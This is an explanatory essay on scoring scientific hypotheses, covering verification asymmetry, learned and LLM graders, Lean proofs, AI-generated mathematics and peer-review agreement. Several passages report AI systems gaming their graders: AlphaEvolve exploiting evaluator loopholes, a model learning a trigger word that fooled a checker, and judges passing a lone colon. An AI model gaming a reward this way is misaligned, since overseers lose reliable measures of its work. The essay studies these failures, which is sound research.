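# Grading the quality of scientific hypotheses: why verifiable answers are easy to score and interesting hypotheses are not

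## What is graded when a hypothesis is graded

Grading a scientific hypothesis means scoring it before anyone knows whether it is true. Many answers don't need to be judged in advance, because checking them takes very little effort. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, however long the puzzle took to solve. By contrast, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes one sentence to propose but would take years to test for benefits in a general population.

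Scientists, journals and funders have always had to choose among untested proposals. The choice has become more pressing because language models can now write hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them. Developers also need a score to train models to write better ones. For grading, a hypothesis is a proposed answer to a scientific question, not yet established but specific enough that some observation would count against it. Work on AI often uses the word more loosely. Wu and Rajtmajer (2025), in *What Are Research Hypotheses?*, found it applied to broad research ideas, to any untested claim, and to whole proposals with a background section and a test plan. This affects grading because a careful test plan can raise the score of a proposal whose central claim is dull.

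### Verifier's law

Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean the gap between the effort of solving a problem and the effort of checking a solution. The gap varies widely between problems. On *BrowseComp*, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, the model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to check one, according to *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025). Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much effort as adding them, because the checker has to redo the addition. For the diet, checking an answer takes more effort than coming up with one.

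An easy check is valuable because it also provides a crude way to solve the problem, by proposing and testing candidates until one passes. That search may still be long, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) links the question of whether a cleverer method can always avoid it to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The paper also notes that when the check is only an approximate judgement of quality, picking the highest-scoring candidates raises their expected quality but no longer guarantees that any of them is correct.

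Wei derives "verifier's law" from this asymmetry, which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Five conditions make a task verifiable. The table applies them to two examples. The first is a program that comes with unit tests, which run the program on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The second is a typical hypothesis in biology, such as the claim that a certain protein lets tumours resist a certain drug.

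| Condition | Program with unit tests | Hypothesis in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once people accept the tests | People may come to agree on whether it held up, and still disagree on whether it deserved a test |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes | Weeks to years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes, with more computers | Only as far as benches, animals or patients allow |
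| Low noise: the check tracks real quality closely | Mostly, though tests miss some bugs | Partly, since an experiment can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the hypothesis |
| Continuous reward: many solutions to one problem can be ranked | Often, by share of tests passed or by running time | Effect sizes give a ranking, but not a ranking by importance |

Speed and scale are partly engineering problems, and laboratory robots ease them, but objective truth is harder to engineer. With programs, somebody did the difficult part in advance by writing the tests. This front-loading, as Wei describes it, lets coding-practice sites check any submission immediately. But *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that checking is easy only after the specification exists, and that writing the specification is itself an act of generation, with the same difficulties. Nobody can write the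 answer key for an open scientific question. A test suite also checks the thousandth program as easily as the first, whereas every reader who wants to know whether a scientific argument is reliable has to reconstruct it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) counts this effort once per verifier.

As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most benchmarks people have proposed for AI are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved them. This is weaker support than it looks because, as Wei also observes, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular. Researchers worked mostly on tasks they could score, so the record contains few serious attempts at the other kind. The mechanism behind the law is more persuasive. A fast and accurate check gives a learning system many informative corrections per hour,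 whereas a clinical trial gives it one every few years.

### The qualities inside a good hypothesis

Even a perfect experiment shows only whether a hypothesis is true. Someone who calls an untested hypothesis good may mean several other things: that nobody has proposed it before (novelty), that some observation could count against it (testability), that a real laboratory could make that observation (feasibility), that it is probably true, that much would follow if it were true (importance), or that it is cheap to test. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, explicitly separates importance and feasibility from probability, because a conservative hypothesis may be likely but unimportant, while a radical one may be unlikely but transformative.

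Grading forms tend to blur these distinctions. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the novelty question is about "new, unseen, and interesting ideas", so an original but boring hypothesis has no obvious place on the scale. The feasibility question also covers testability. The probability question is about how believable a hypothesis sounds and includes whether it is intuitive, so the score depends as much on the reader's expectations as on nature. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes a system that proposes hypotheses about how AI models work, uses novelty, impact and testability as criteria, but not probability. Its novelty criterion also requires new insight, and its testability criterion requires a feasible experiment. Two graders can therefore disagree about a hypothesis's novelty because they are scoring different things.

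The qualities also conflict. A hypothesis close to what everyone already believes is likely to be true but unlikely to be new. Suppose a laboratory can run only one three-month experiment. Hypothesis A is that a blood-pressure drug known to work in 50-year-olds also works in 55-year-olds, and the laboratory puts its chance of being true at 98%. Hypothesis B is that the same drug slows a kidney disease that has no treatment, and the laboratory puts its chance at 10%. Both experiments cost the same. Testing A will almost certainly not change what doctors prescribe. Testing B will probably fail, but it could produce a treatment, and a clear negative result would at least let other laboratories look elsewhere. A grader that scored hypotheses by their probability of being true would pick A, but most scientists would presumably pick B.

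This does not mean that a hypothesis is better just because it is improbable. If B had a one-in-a-million chance of being true, or took twenty years to test, A might be the better use of the money, or the laboratory might do well to test neither. Whether a hypothesis is worth the time and money needed to test it depends on all of these qualities together.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Philosophers of science call the judgement in question pursuit. Larry Laudan distinguished in 1977 between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means judging that it deserves further work. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, stress that a scientist can pursue a theory without believing it at all. Charles Sanders Peirce had already put the choice in economic terms in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903). If one hypothesis takes two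 or three days to test and another takes a month, Peirce would try the quick one first, "even if its apparent likelihood is a good deal less". He thought likelihood mattered only through its effect on the economy of money, time, thought and energy.

Karl Popper went further and counted improbability in a theory's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a theory with more content is less probable and easier to test: "all metals expand when heated" can fail in more ways than "copper expands when heated", and teaches more if it survives. But more content is not always better, because adding an unrelated claim to a hypothesis also lowers its probability without giving scientists more reason to test it. Laudan's own rule was to pursue the research tradition with the highest rate of progress in solving problems. Von Eckardt (1990) disputes this rule in *Some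 Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*. Duerr and Fischer return to Peirce and weigh expected gain in knowledge against cost. Sometimes the gain is nearly certain, as with the search for the Higgs boson, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether or not they found the particle. Usually it is not, and then Duerr and Fischer rely on the reasoned judgement of competent scientists, which they say typically cannot be reduced to a calculation. If so, grading hypotheses this way will be hard to automate.

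### How a grade becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader gives it a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes outputs like the high-reward ones more likely. The grader may be a program, a person, a panel, another language model or an experiment. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a common method in which the model attempts the same problem several times and the procedure compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the model writes eight programs, and each earns 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If two pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing programs are 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the failing ones are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training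 repeats this step many times, so a grader that needs three months per answer is of little use.

Where no program can do the checking, developers often train a reward model, which learns to predict which of two outputs people or institutions prefer. The training data are pairs with one chosen and one rejected item. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Each item $i$ gets a score $r_i$, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

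$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The model can then score outputs that no person has seen. It has learned which outputs the judges chose, but the data don't include their reasons, such as novelty, plausibility or good prose, unless somebody recorded them.

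An LLM judge does not require this training. Developers prompt an existing large language model to score or compare outputs, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *Mechanist* uses GPT-5.6-sol this way to score every hypothesis.

Researchers usually measure such a grader by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the item that a reference label prefers. With ties excluded, guessing gives 50%. The figure means little without rater agreement, which is how often two people who judge the same items independently prefer the same one. Suppose two scientists compare 100 pairs of hypotheses and agree on 65. If each picks the better hypothesis with the same probability $q$ on every pair, and their mistakes are independent, they should agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which makes $q$ about 0.77. A flawless grader would then score only about 77% against either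 scientist's labels, and a score of 70% would be respectable. High agreement does not prove that the judgments are good, because judges can share a bias. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading LLM judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

### Three questions for any grader

Anyone relying on a grader of hypotheses can ask what it measures, how well it agrees with anything independent of it, and what happens when a system is optimised against it. Most graders score a proxy, a measurable quantity such as citations that stands in for the quality people care about. *SciNets* (2026), a system that builds hypotheses by linking findings across papers, shows why independence matters. It reports average scores for novelty, feasibility and testability on six research questions, and all eighteen averages fall between 0.78 and 0.91.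 The same model wrote the hypotheses and assigned the scores, so without an outside comparison, nobody can tell whether the scores reflect good hypotheses or lenient grading. *SciNets* rightly treats them as indicators of the model's behaviour, not as measures of scientific quality.

Optimisation also carries a risk of overoptimisation, which means pushing a proxy score so far that true quality stops rising or falls. A grader's mistakes do not necessarily cause this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, to write short Python programs and deliberately inverted the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. With 20% of groups inverted, the model finished within one percentage point of the score it reached with clean tests, although the uncertainty allowed for a loss of nearly three points. At 40%, performance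 dropped substantially. This is mostly because inverting a group reverses its push on the model, so if a fraction $p$ of groups is inverted, the average push is $1-2p$ times the clean one. At 20%, the push is 0.6 times as strong but still in the right direction. When the researchers replaced the tests with a language model that guessed their results, the outcome depended heavily on which model they used as the judge. In single runs, the best score was 0.871 with a larger judge and 0.704 with a smaller one, compared with 0.900 for real tests.

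Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger "python". A model trained with a sound checker got 85.6% of problems right, while one trained with the flawed checker got 0.6% right. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. So whether a model can learn to trigger a grader's errors matters more to the grader's safety as a training target than its overall error rate. LLM judges do make errors that can be triggered. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges approved a response that contained only a colon. A judge of hypotheses has only prose to evaluate, and King warns that in language models linguistic plausibility is only weakly connected to truth. A model in training could raise its score by making its hypotheses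 sound more plausible, and months might pass before any experiment contradicted them.

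## Proofs and programs, where a machine can check the answer

One geometry problem is to find the smallest regular hexagon that can hold eleven non-overlapping regular hexagons with sides of length 1. Grading an answer takes no expertise, because a program can test whether any two hexagons overlap and then measure the hexagon around them. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and rewrite code, reduced the side of the outer hexagon from the previous record of 3.943 to 3.931.

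### How AlphaEvolve packs hexagons

A person starts AlphaEvolve with a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator, which is the program that scores candidates. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe what follows as a loop that mimics natural selection. For the hexagons, one round goes roughly like this:

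1. AlphaEvolve takes some of the higher-scoring programs from its stored population and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model changes their code. It might tilt the central hexagons by a few degrees, or replace a fixed layout with a search over many layouts.
3. AlphaEvolve runs the new program, which outputs a position and an angle for each hexagon. The evaluator tests all 55 pairs for overlap and finds the smallest outer hexagon that contains all 66 corners. Any overlap means failure. Otherwise, a smaller outer hexagon earns a higher score.
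4. The best programs join the population, and the next round draws on them.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve uses techniques that preserve diversity among its programs, such as evolving several populations side by side. If it kept only its best program, every later attempt would be a variation on one layout, even if that layout were a dead end.

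The puzzle meets all five of the conditions behind Wei's verifier's law. Being able to rank solutions matters most here. A side of 3.940 beats one of 3.943, which shows that the search is moving in the right direction. Some easy checks provide little of this guidance. Multiplying two numbers shows at once whether they are the factors of a 600-digit number, but a wrong guess gives almost no hint of the right one.

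Even for the hexagons, the evaluator can't show that a record is unbeatable. It can confirm the record by checking one arrangement, but somebody would have to rule out every other arrangement to show that nobody can beat it, and running the evaluator more often won't do that. Comparing areas gives only a weak lower bound. An outer hexagon of side $s$ has $s^2$ times the area of a unit hexagon, so eleven cannot fit unless $s^2 \geq 11$. The side must therefore be at least 3.317, which leaves a wide gap below 3.931.

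The evaluator also does not measure whether the problem of the eleven hexagons matters. People judge that before the loop starts, when they choose what to work on. Georgiev and colleagues chose 67 problems from several areas of mathematics, and AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). Writing down what counts as a solution can take much longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

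### What a proof checker guarantees

A packing is a single object that a program can measure. Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so no program can check every case, and mathematicians write proofs instead. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI system writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

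The guarantee holds only if the kernel is sound and the proof is complete. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that made the kernel unsound. Lean also compiles files that have a placeholder in place of part of a proof, giving only a warning. Users can detect these placeholders by having Lean list every assumption a proof depends on.

The harder condition is that the formal statement must say what its author meant. The mathematics blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$,

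$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because no proof of a false statement will compile. Mistakes that make a statement trivially true are more dangerous. If a statement accidentally contains conditions that no number can meet, it is true only because it applies to no numbers, and a very short proof will pass.

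A Lean expert can find the error in the Fermat example by reading two lines, but other statements are far longer. In November 2026 a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main mathematical library. The company Axiom had recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library determine what the theorem's statement means, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most irregular groups. Xena calls the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. Presumably this is because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

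Running the check can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic formalised a proof of the real Fermat's Last Theorem, the code came to 13 million lines. The blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even so, compiling the code takes far less effort than reading it.

Some AI enthusiasts want to formalise all of mathematics as soon as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. One risk is that thousands of later proofs could build on a faulty definition and still compile.

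### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model did not choose them itself. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that it mostly used a single prompt.

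*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems posed. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. A 6% success rate is excellent when attempts are this cheap and somebody can tell which ones worked. If each answer had needed a three-month experiment, the exercise would have taken 1,000 years of laboratory time.

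Telling which ones worked was only partly automatic. By Xena's count, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. But of 290 theorems with code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The paper gives a proof of the full conjecture, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. Five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, although the blog's author had no reason to expect problems.

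The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. A proof checker is very good at catching such mistakes, because a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the previous one. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for frontier mathematics.

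An error can also spread further when new results depend on each other. The release includes a paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether some algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The paper's proof uses two other new results from the release.

### How mathematicians judged the results

Lean code doesn't include a score for how interesting a result is, so people had to judge that. Leech and colleagues reviewed individual results and commented separately on significance, originality, follow-up work and practical use. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. The model proved that none of them lies in the eighth of the strip nearest either edge. Mathematicians had previously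 ruled out only a narrowing sliver along each edge.

Leech and colleagues call the significance of this result unprecedented. On originality they quote the verdict "nothing much", with a question mark, because the paper's stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. The result had already led to follow-up work, and they see no practical use for it. A single score for interest would have to average these judgments, and two sensible mathematicians could easily weight them differently.

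Many mathematicians also judged the ideas in the proofs separately from the theorems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his own favourite tricks, and two papers that used it, in the solutions to two very different problems, and calls the solutions "deeply creative". In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expects mathematicians who understand the new ideas in all 372 to do many new things with them. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, objecting that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", which Aaronson compares to Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all those identities.

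These expert comments are weak evidence about how well experts can grade interest. Proofs and Prompts asked for gut feelings within two days of the release, and commenters chose which results to discuss. Nobody had several mathematicians score the same results independently, so we don't know how often they would have agreed.

A result can also become less interesting after it has been graded. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. This puts all the zeros on the centre line, so it implies the October result for the zeta function, though not for the related functions that the October paper also covers. The October proof is still correct, but its result for the zeta function no longer stands out.

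### Counting the problems that matter

Measuring how much AI has added to mathematics requires deciding which problems count. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

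Most of the AI results were general proofs, which gives some reason to doubt that AI succeeds mainly where answers are easiest to check. Counterexamples are often easier to check because, as with a hexagon packing, a single object settles the question and a program can often test it. They made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's release.

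Mentions are a sensible measure of importance for old problems. Papers often mention a conjecture because other theorems depend on it, which is one form of importance. But papers also mention problems for being old, famous or easy to explain. A new conjecture has no mentions, however good it is, so the method cannot grade new ideas.

Other measures have the same limitation, since they too start from problems that people have already noticed:

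- *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts solutions to problems on existing lists, such as Hilbert's, and describes this as a crude metric.
- Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of open problems that sorts them into tiers of significance, mostly on the advice of an editorial board of mathematicians.
- ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare pairs of problems and combines the results into a ranking.

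ProofAtlas asks the models to consider, among other things, what a solution would mean, how central the problem is to its field and how famous it is. It warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus. The models were presumably trained on the same papers that djbinder counted, so the two rankings may agree without being independent. OpenAI's release included proofs for 90 of the top 500 problems in ProofAtlas.

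The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that good open problems could run short even though there are infinitely many possible questions. Anyone can ask for the $10^{10^{10}}$th digit of pi, but the answer would probably reveal nothing about other questions. A problem can also be too easy or too far beyond known techniques for anyone to learn much from attempting it. So a problem's value depends partly on what mathematicians can already do, and no one can judge it from the problem's statement alone.

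Old problems also need judgement. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. Erdős sometimes stated them unclearly, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved. Some had been solved years earlier, but nobody had connected the solutions with the list. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new.

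### When the check itself is wrong

Programs usually have weaker checks than proofs, because a test suite runs only the cases somebody thought of. SWE-bench Verified, long a leading test of AI programming, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and uses the project's tests to decide whether the model has fixed it. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

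A test can do this if, for example, it requires a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The two faults then make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix will use the expected name and pass, while one that works out an equally good fix by itself will fail. The score is still objective in that anyone who runs the tests gets the same number.

Evaluators can also accept answers that they should reject, and an optimising system will search for these. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon" and report that AlphaEvolve repeatedly exploited loopholes in their evaluators. Some loopholes arose because an evaluator checked a condition at only finitely many points. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it at only 1,000 points, AlphaEvolve can raise its score with a function that dips below zero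 between those points.

A careless evaluator would create the same problem for the hexagons. Computers round numbers, so a programmer might ignore tiny overlaps. But the new record beat the old one by only 0.012. If the evaluator ignored overlaps of up to 0.01, AlphaEvolve could squeeze every hexagon slightly into its neighbours and report a false record. Once people notice such a loophole, they can close it with stricter arithmetic, and they can check the drawing for overlaps. Learned graders are harder to repair when a system overoptimises against them, because there is no single faulty line of code to correct.

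Even in mathematics, checking an answer can take more effort than producing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes, but someone who sees only the product has no publicly known practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. A programmer can easily write a program that is sure to stop, but no general method can tell for every program whether it will stop.

One reply is that the producer should have to supply evidence with the answer. Checking the product is easy again if the two primes come with it, and a buyer can reject any program that comes without a clear argument that it stops. This works well in mathematics, where a formal proof is this kind of evidence. It works less well for claims that something is absent. If a reviewer finds a security hole in software, other people can usually confirm it quickly, but confirming that there are no holes means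 considering everything an attacker might try, and the author may have hidden one on purpose. Nobody knows what evidence would show that a conjecture is interesting.

### Scoring the interest of conjectures automatically

Researchers have nevertheless tried to write programs that recognise interesting mathematics. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz developed Graffiti, a program that proposes inequalities about networks of points and links. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between points in a connected network never exceeds the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between them. Fan Chung published a proof in 1988.

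Graffiti could generate far more inequalities than anyone wanted to read, so Fajtlowicz added a filter, which Larson and Van Cleemput describe in *Automated Conjecturing I* (2016). The program keeps a new inequality only if it holds for every network in its database and gives a tighter bound than all the earlier inequalities for at least one of them. Suppose the earlier conjectures imply that some quantity is at most 9 for a certain network, and a new one lowers that bound to 7. The program keeps the new conjecture if no stored network is a counterexample. This test is precise and takes little computation, but it only checks whether a conjecture adds anything to the program's earlier ones, not whether mathematicians care about the quantity.

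Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to learn a measure of interest in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025). Their system starts with a few basic notions, builds new concepts from them, and makes conjectures that it tries to prove. It uses a scoring function to choose which concepts are interesting enough to develop further. A language model writes and improves this function in a loop much like AlphaEvolve's, and a function is rated highly if it leads the system to concepts that mathematicians already use, such as prime numbers. The evolved functions beat hand-written ones in elementary number theory and in finite fields, a branch of algebra.

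This makes interest verifiable by replacing it with the rediscovery of known concepts, which a program can count. It is a reasonable place to start, because a measure that missed prime numbers would be hard to trust. But people have already found these concepts worthwhile, and a high score on them doesn't show whether the function has captured something general about fruitful concepts or something peculiar to elementary arithmetic.

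Another approach rewards difficulty. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Poesia and colleagues trained a system that begins with only axioms, proposes conjectures and tries to prove them. It learns to propose conjectures that are provable but hard for its current abilities, so the conjectures get harder as it improves. This resembles Tao's point about problems that are neither too easy nor impossible, and the proof checker supplies the labels without human opinion. But the reward leaves out Tao's other requirement, that a problem should shed light on other questions, so a digit of pi would meet the standard if the system could only just manage to compute it.

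## How far human reviewers agree on papers and grant proposals

Researchers usually test an automatic grader of hypotheses against human judgement, so it matters how often people agree. Conferences and research funders have measured agreement several times for papers and grant proposals, but nobody measured it for the mathematicians who commented on OpenAI's proofs.

### Two committees for the same papers

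NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. When Cortes and Lawrence chaired it in 2014, they sent a random tenth of the submissions to two committees, which reviewed them independently. They report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%.

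The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that both committees accepted 99 papers and only one accepted another 203, so they disagreed on 23.0% of the papers. Two committees will often agree by chance because most submissions are rejected. If each had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on only 35.1%.

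Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with about 77% if decisions had been random. So if the conference had repeated its review process, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates two committees of three reviewers at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and finds almost the same rate of disagreement for 2021.

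The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers to highlight in talks, and only three were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a grader to find the best few hypotheses among many, since that task is closer to choosing the highlights than to screening out weak papers.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers who had handled the disputed papers why the two committees had disagreed. The reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. Some disagreements were about how much a contribution was worth. Others came from oversight, when one committee missed an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other had found. The experiment may overstate the disagreement a little,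 because some authors replied only to the reviewers who already liked their paper.

### Review scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that only counted each paper's references would agree perfectly without picking the best papers. For a measure independent of the reviewers, they counted citations to the 2014 papers seven years later.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. That may be slightly harsh, because nearly all the accepted papers had scored well, and a narrow range of scores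 tends to weaken any correlation.

The 2014 reviewers also answered a yes-or-no question about whether a paper might have a major impact. Their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, higher than the overall score's, but the two committees' answers had a correlation of only 0.27 with each other, compared with 0.55 for the overall score. A yes-or-no question loses information, which probably explains some of the gap. Still, importance matters most in choosing which hypothesis to test, and these results give no sign that reviewers agree on it more easily than on overall quality. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this reflects clear writing.

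### Grant proposals

A grant proposal, unlike a conference paper, describes work that nobody has done yet, so grading it is closer to grading a hypothesis. But reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also score the investigator, the methods and the research environment.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer consistently turned weaknesses into scores, but that reviewers differed in how they did this. An application with three weaknesses might get a poor score from one reviewer and a decent score from another.

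All 25 applications had eventually won funding, some immediately and some after revision. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee show how including only successful applications can lower reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. If the applications are all about equally good, that share will be small however careful the reviewers are. In another biomedical programme, where three reviewers scored each of 72 applications, the reliability of a single reviewer was between 0.37 and 0.43. When Erosheva and colleagues kept only the top-scoring applications, the estimates fell, sometimes to exactly zero.

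So the zero agreement in Pier and colleagues' experiment does not show that reviewers can't tell good proposals from bad ones, but it is still worrying for a funder that can afford only one application in ten and has to choose among the good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found a similar pattern using a hypothetical funding threshold. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and more expert pairs agreed no more often. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because a poor application is usually far from the threshold.

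Reviewers do not always agree more when the pool includes weak proposals. When 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which had been funded, agreement was low on every part of the official scoring form.

The largest dataset comes from four Norwegian funders. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews and found reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65 for the average score of an application's reviewers. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites similar values, around 0.6, for averaged scores when the sample includes the full range of applications. Single reviewers' scores are much less reliable. Hesselberg and colleagues cite earlier values of 0.17 to 0.37 and calculate that a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

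Hand-picked specialists disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Reviewers' stable habits, such as always marking harshly, accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing a few difficult reviewers would not reduce disagreement much.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by contrast, reports high agreement among reviewers of proposals to a large European fellowship scheme, and suggests that the generally high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. But high agreement does not always help a funder choose. If every reviewer gives every proposal 9 out of 10, they agree perfectly, but the funder cannot use the scores to rank the proposals.

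### NIH scores and later output

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from the results of funded grants. Among 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score that was worse by one standard deviation (about ten percentile points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. These comparisons control for field, year, and the applicant's publication record, earlier grants and institution. Reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that a CV would not have shown.

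The link was also strongest among the best-scored grants, and a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. These results contradict the idea that reviewers can only identify bad work.

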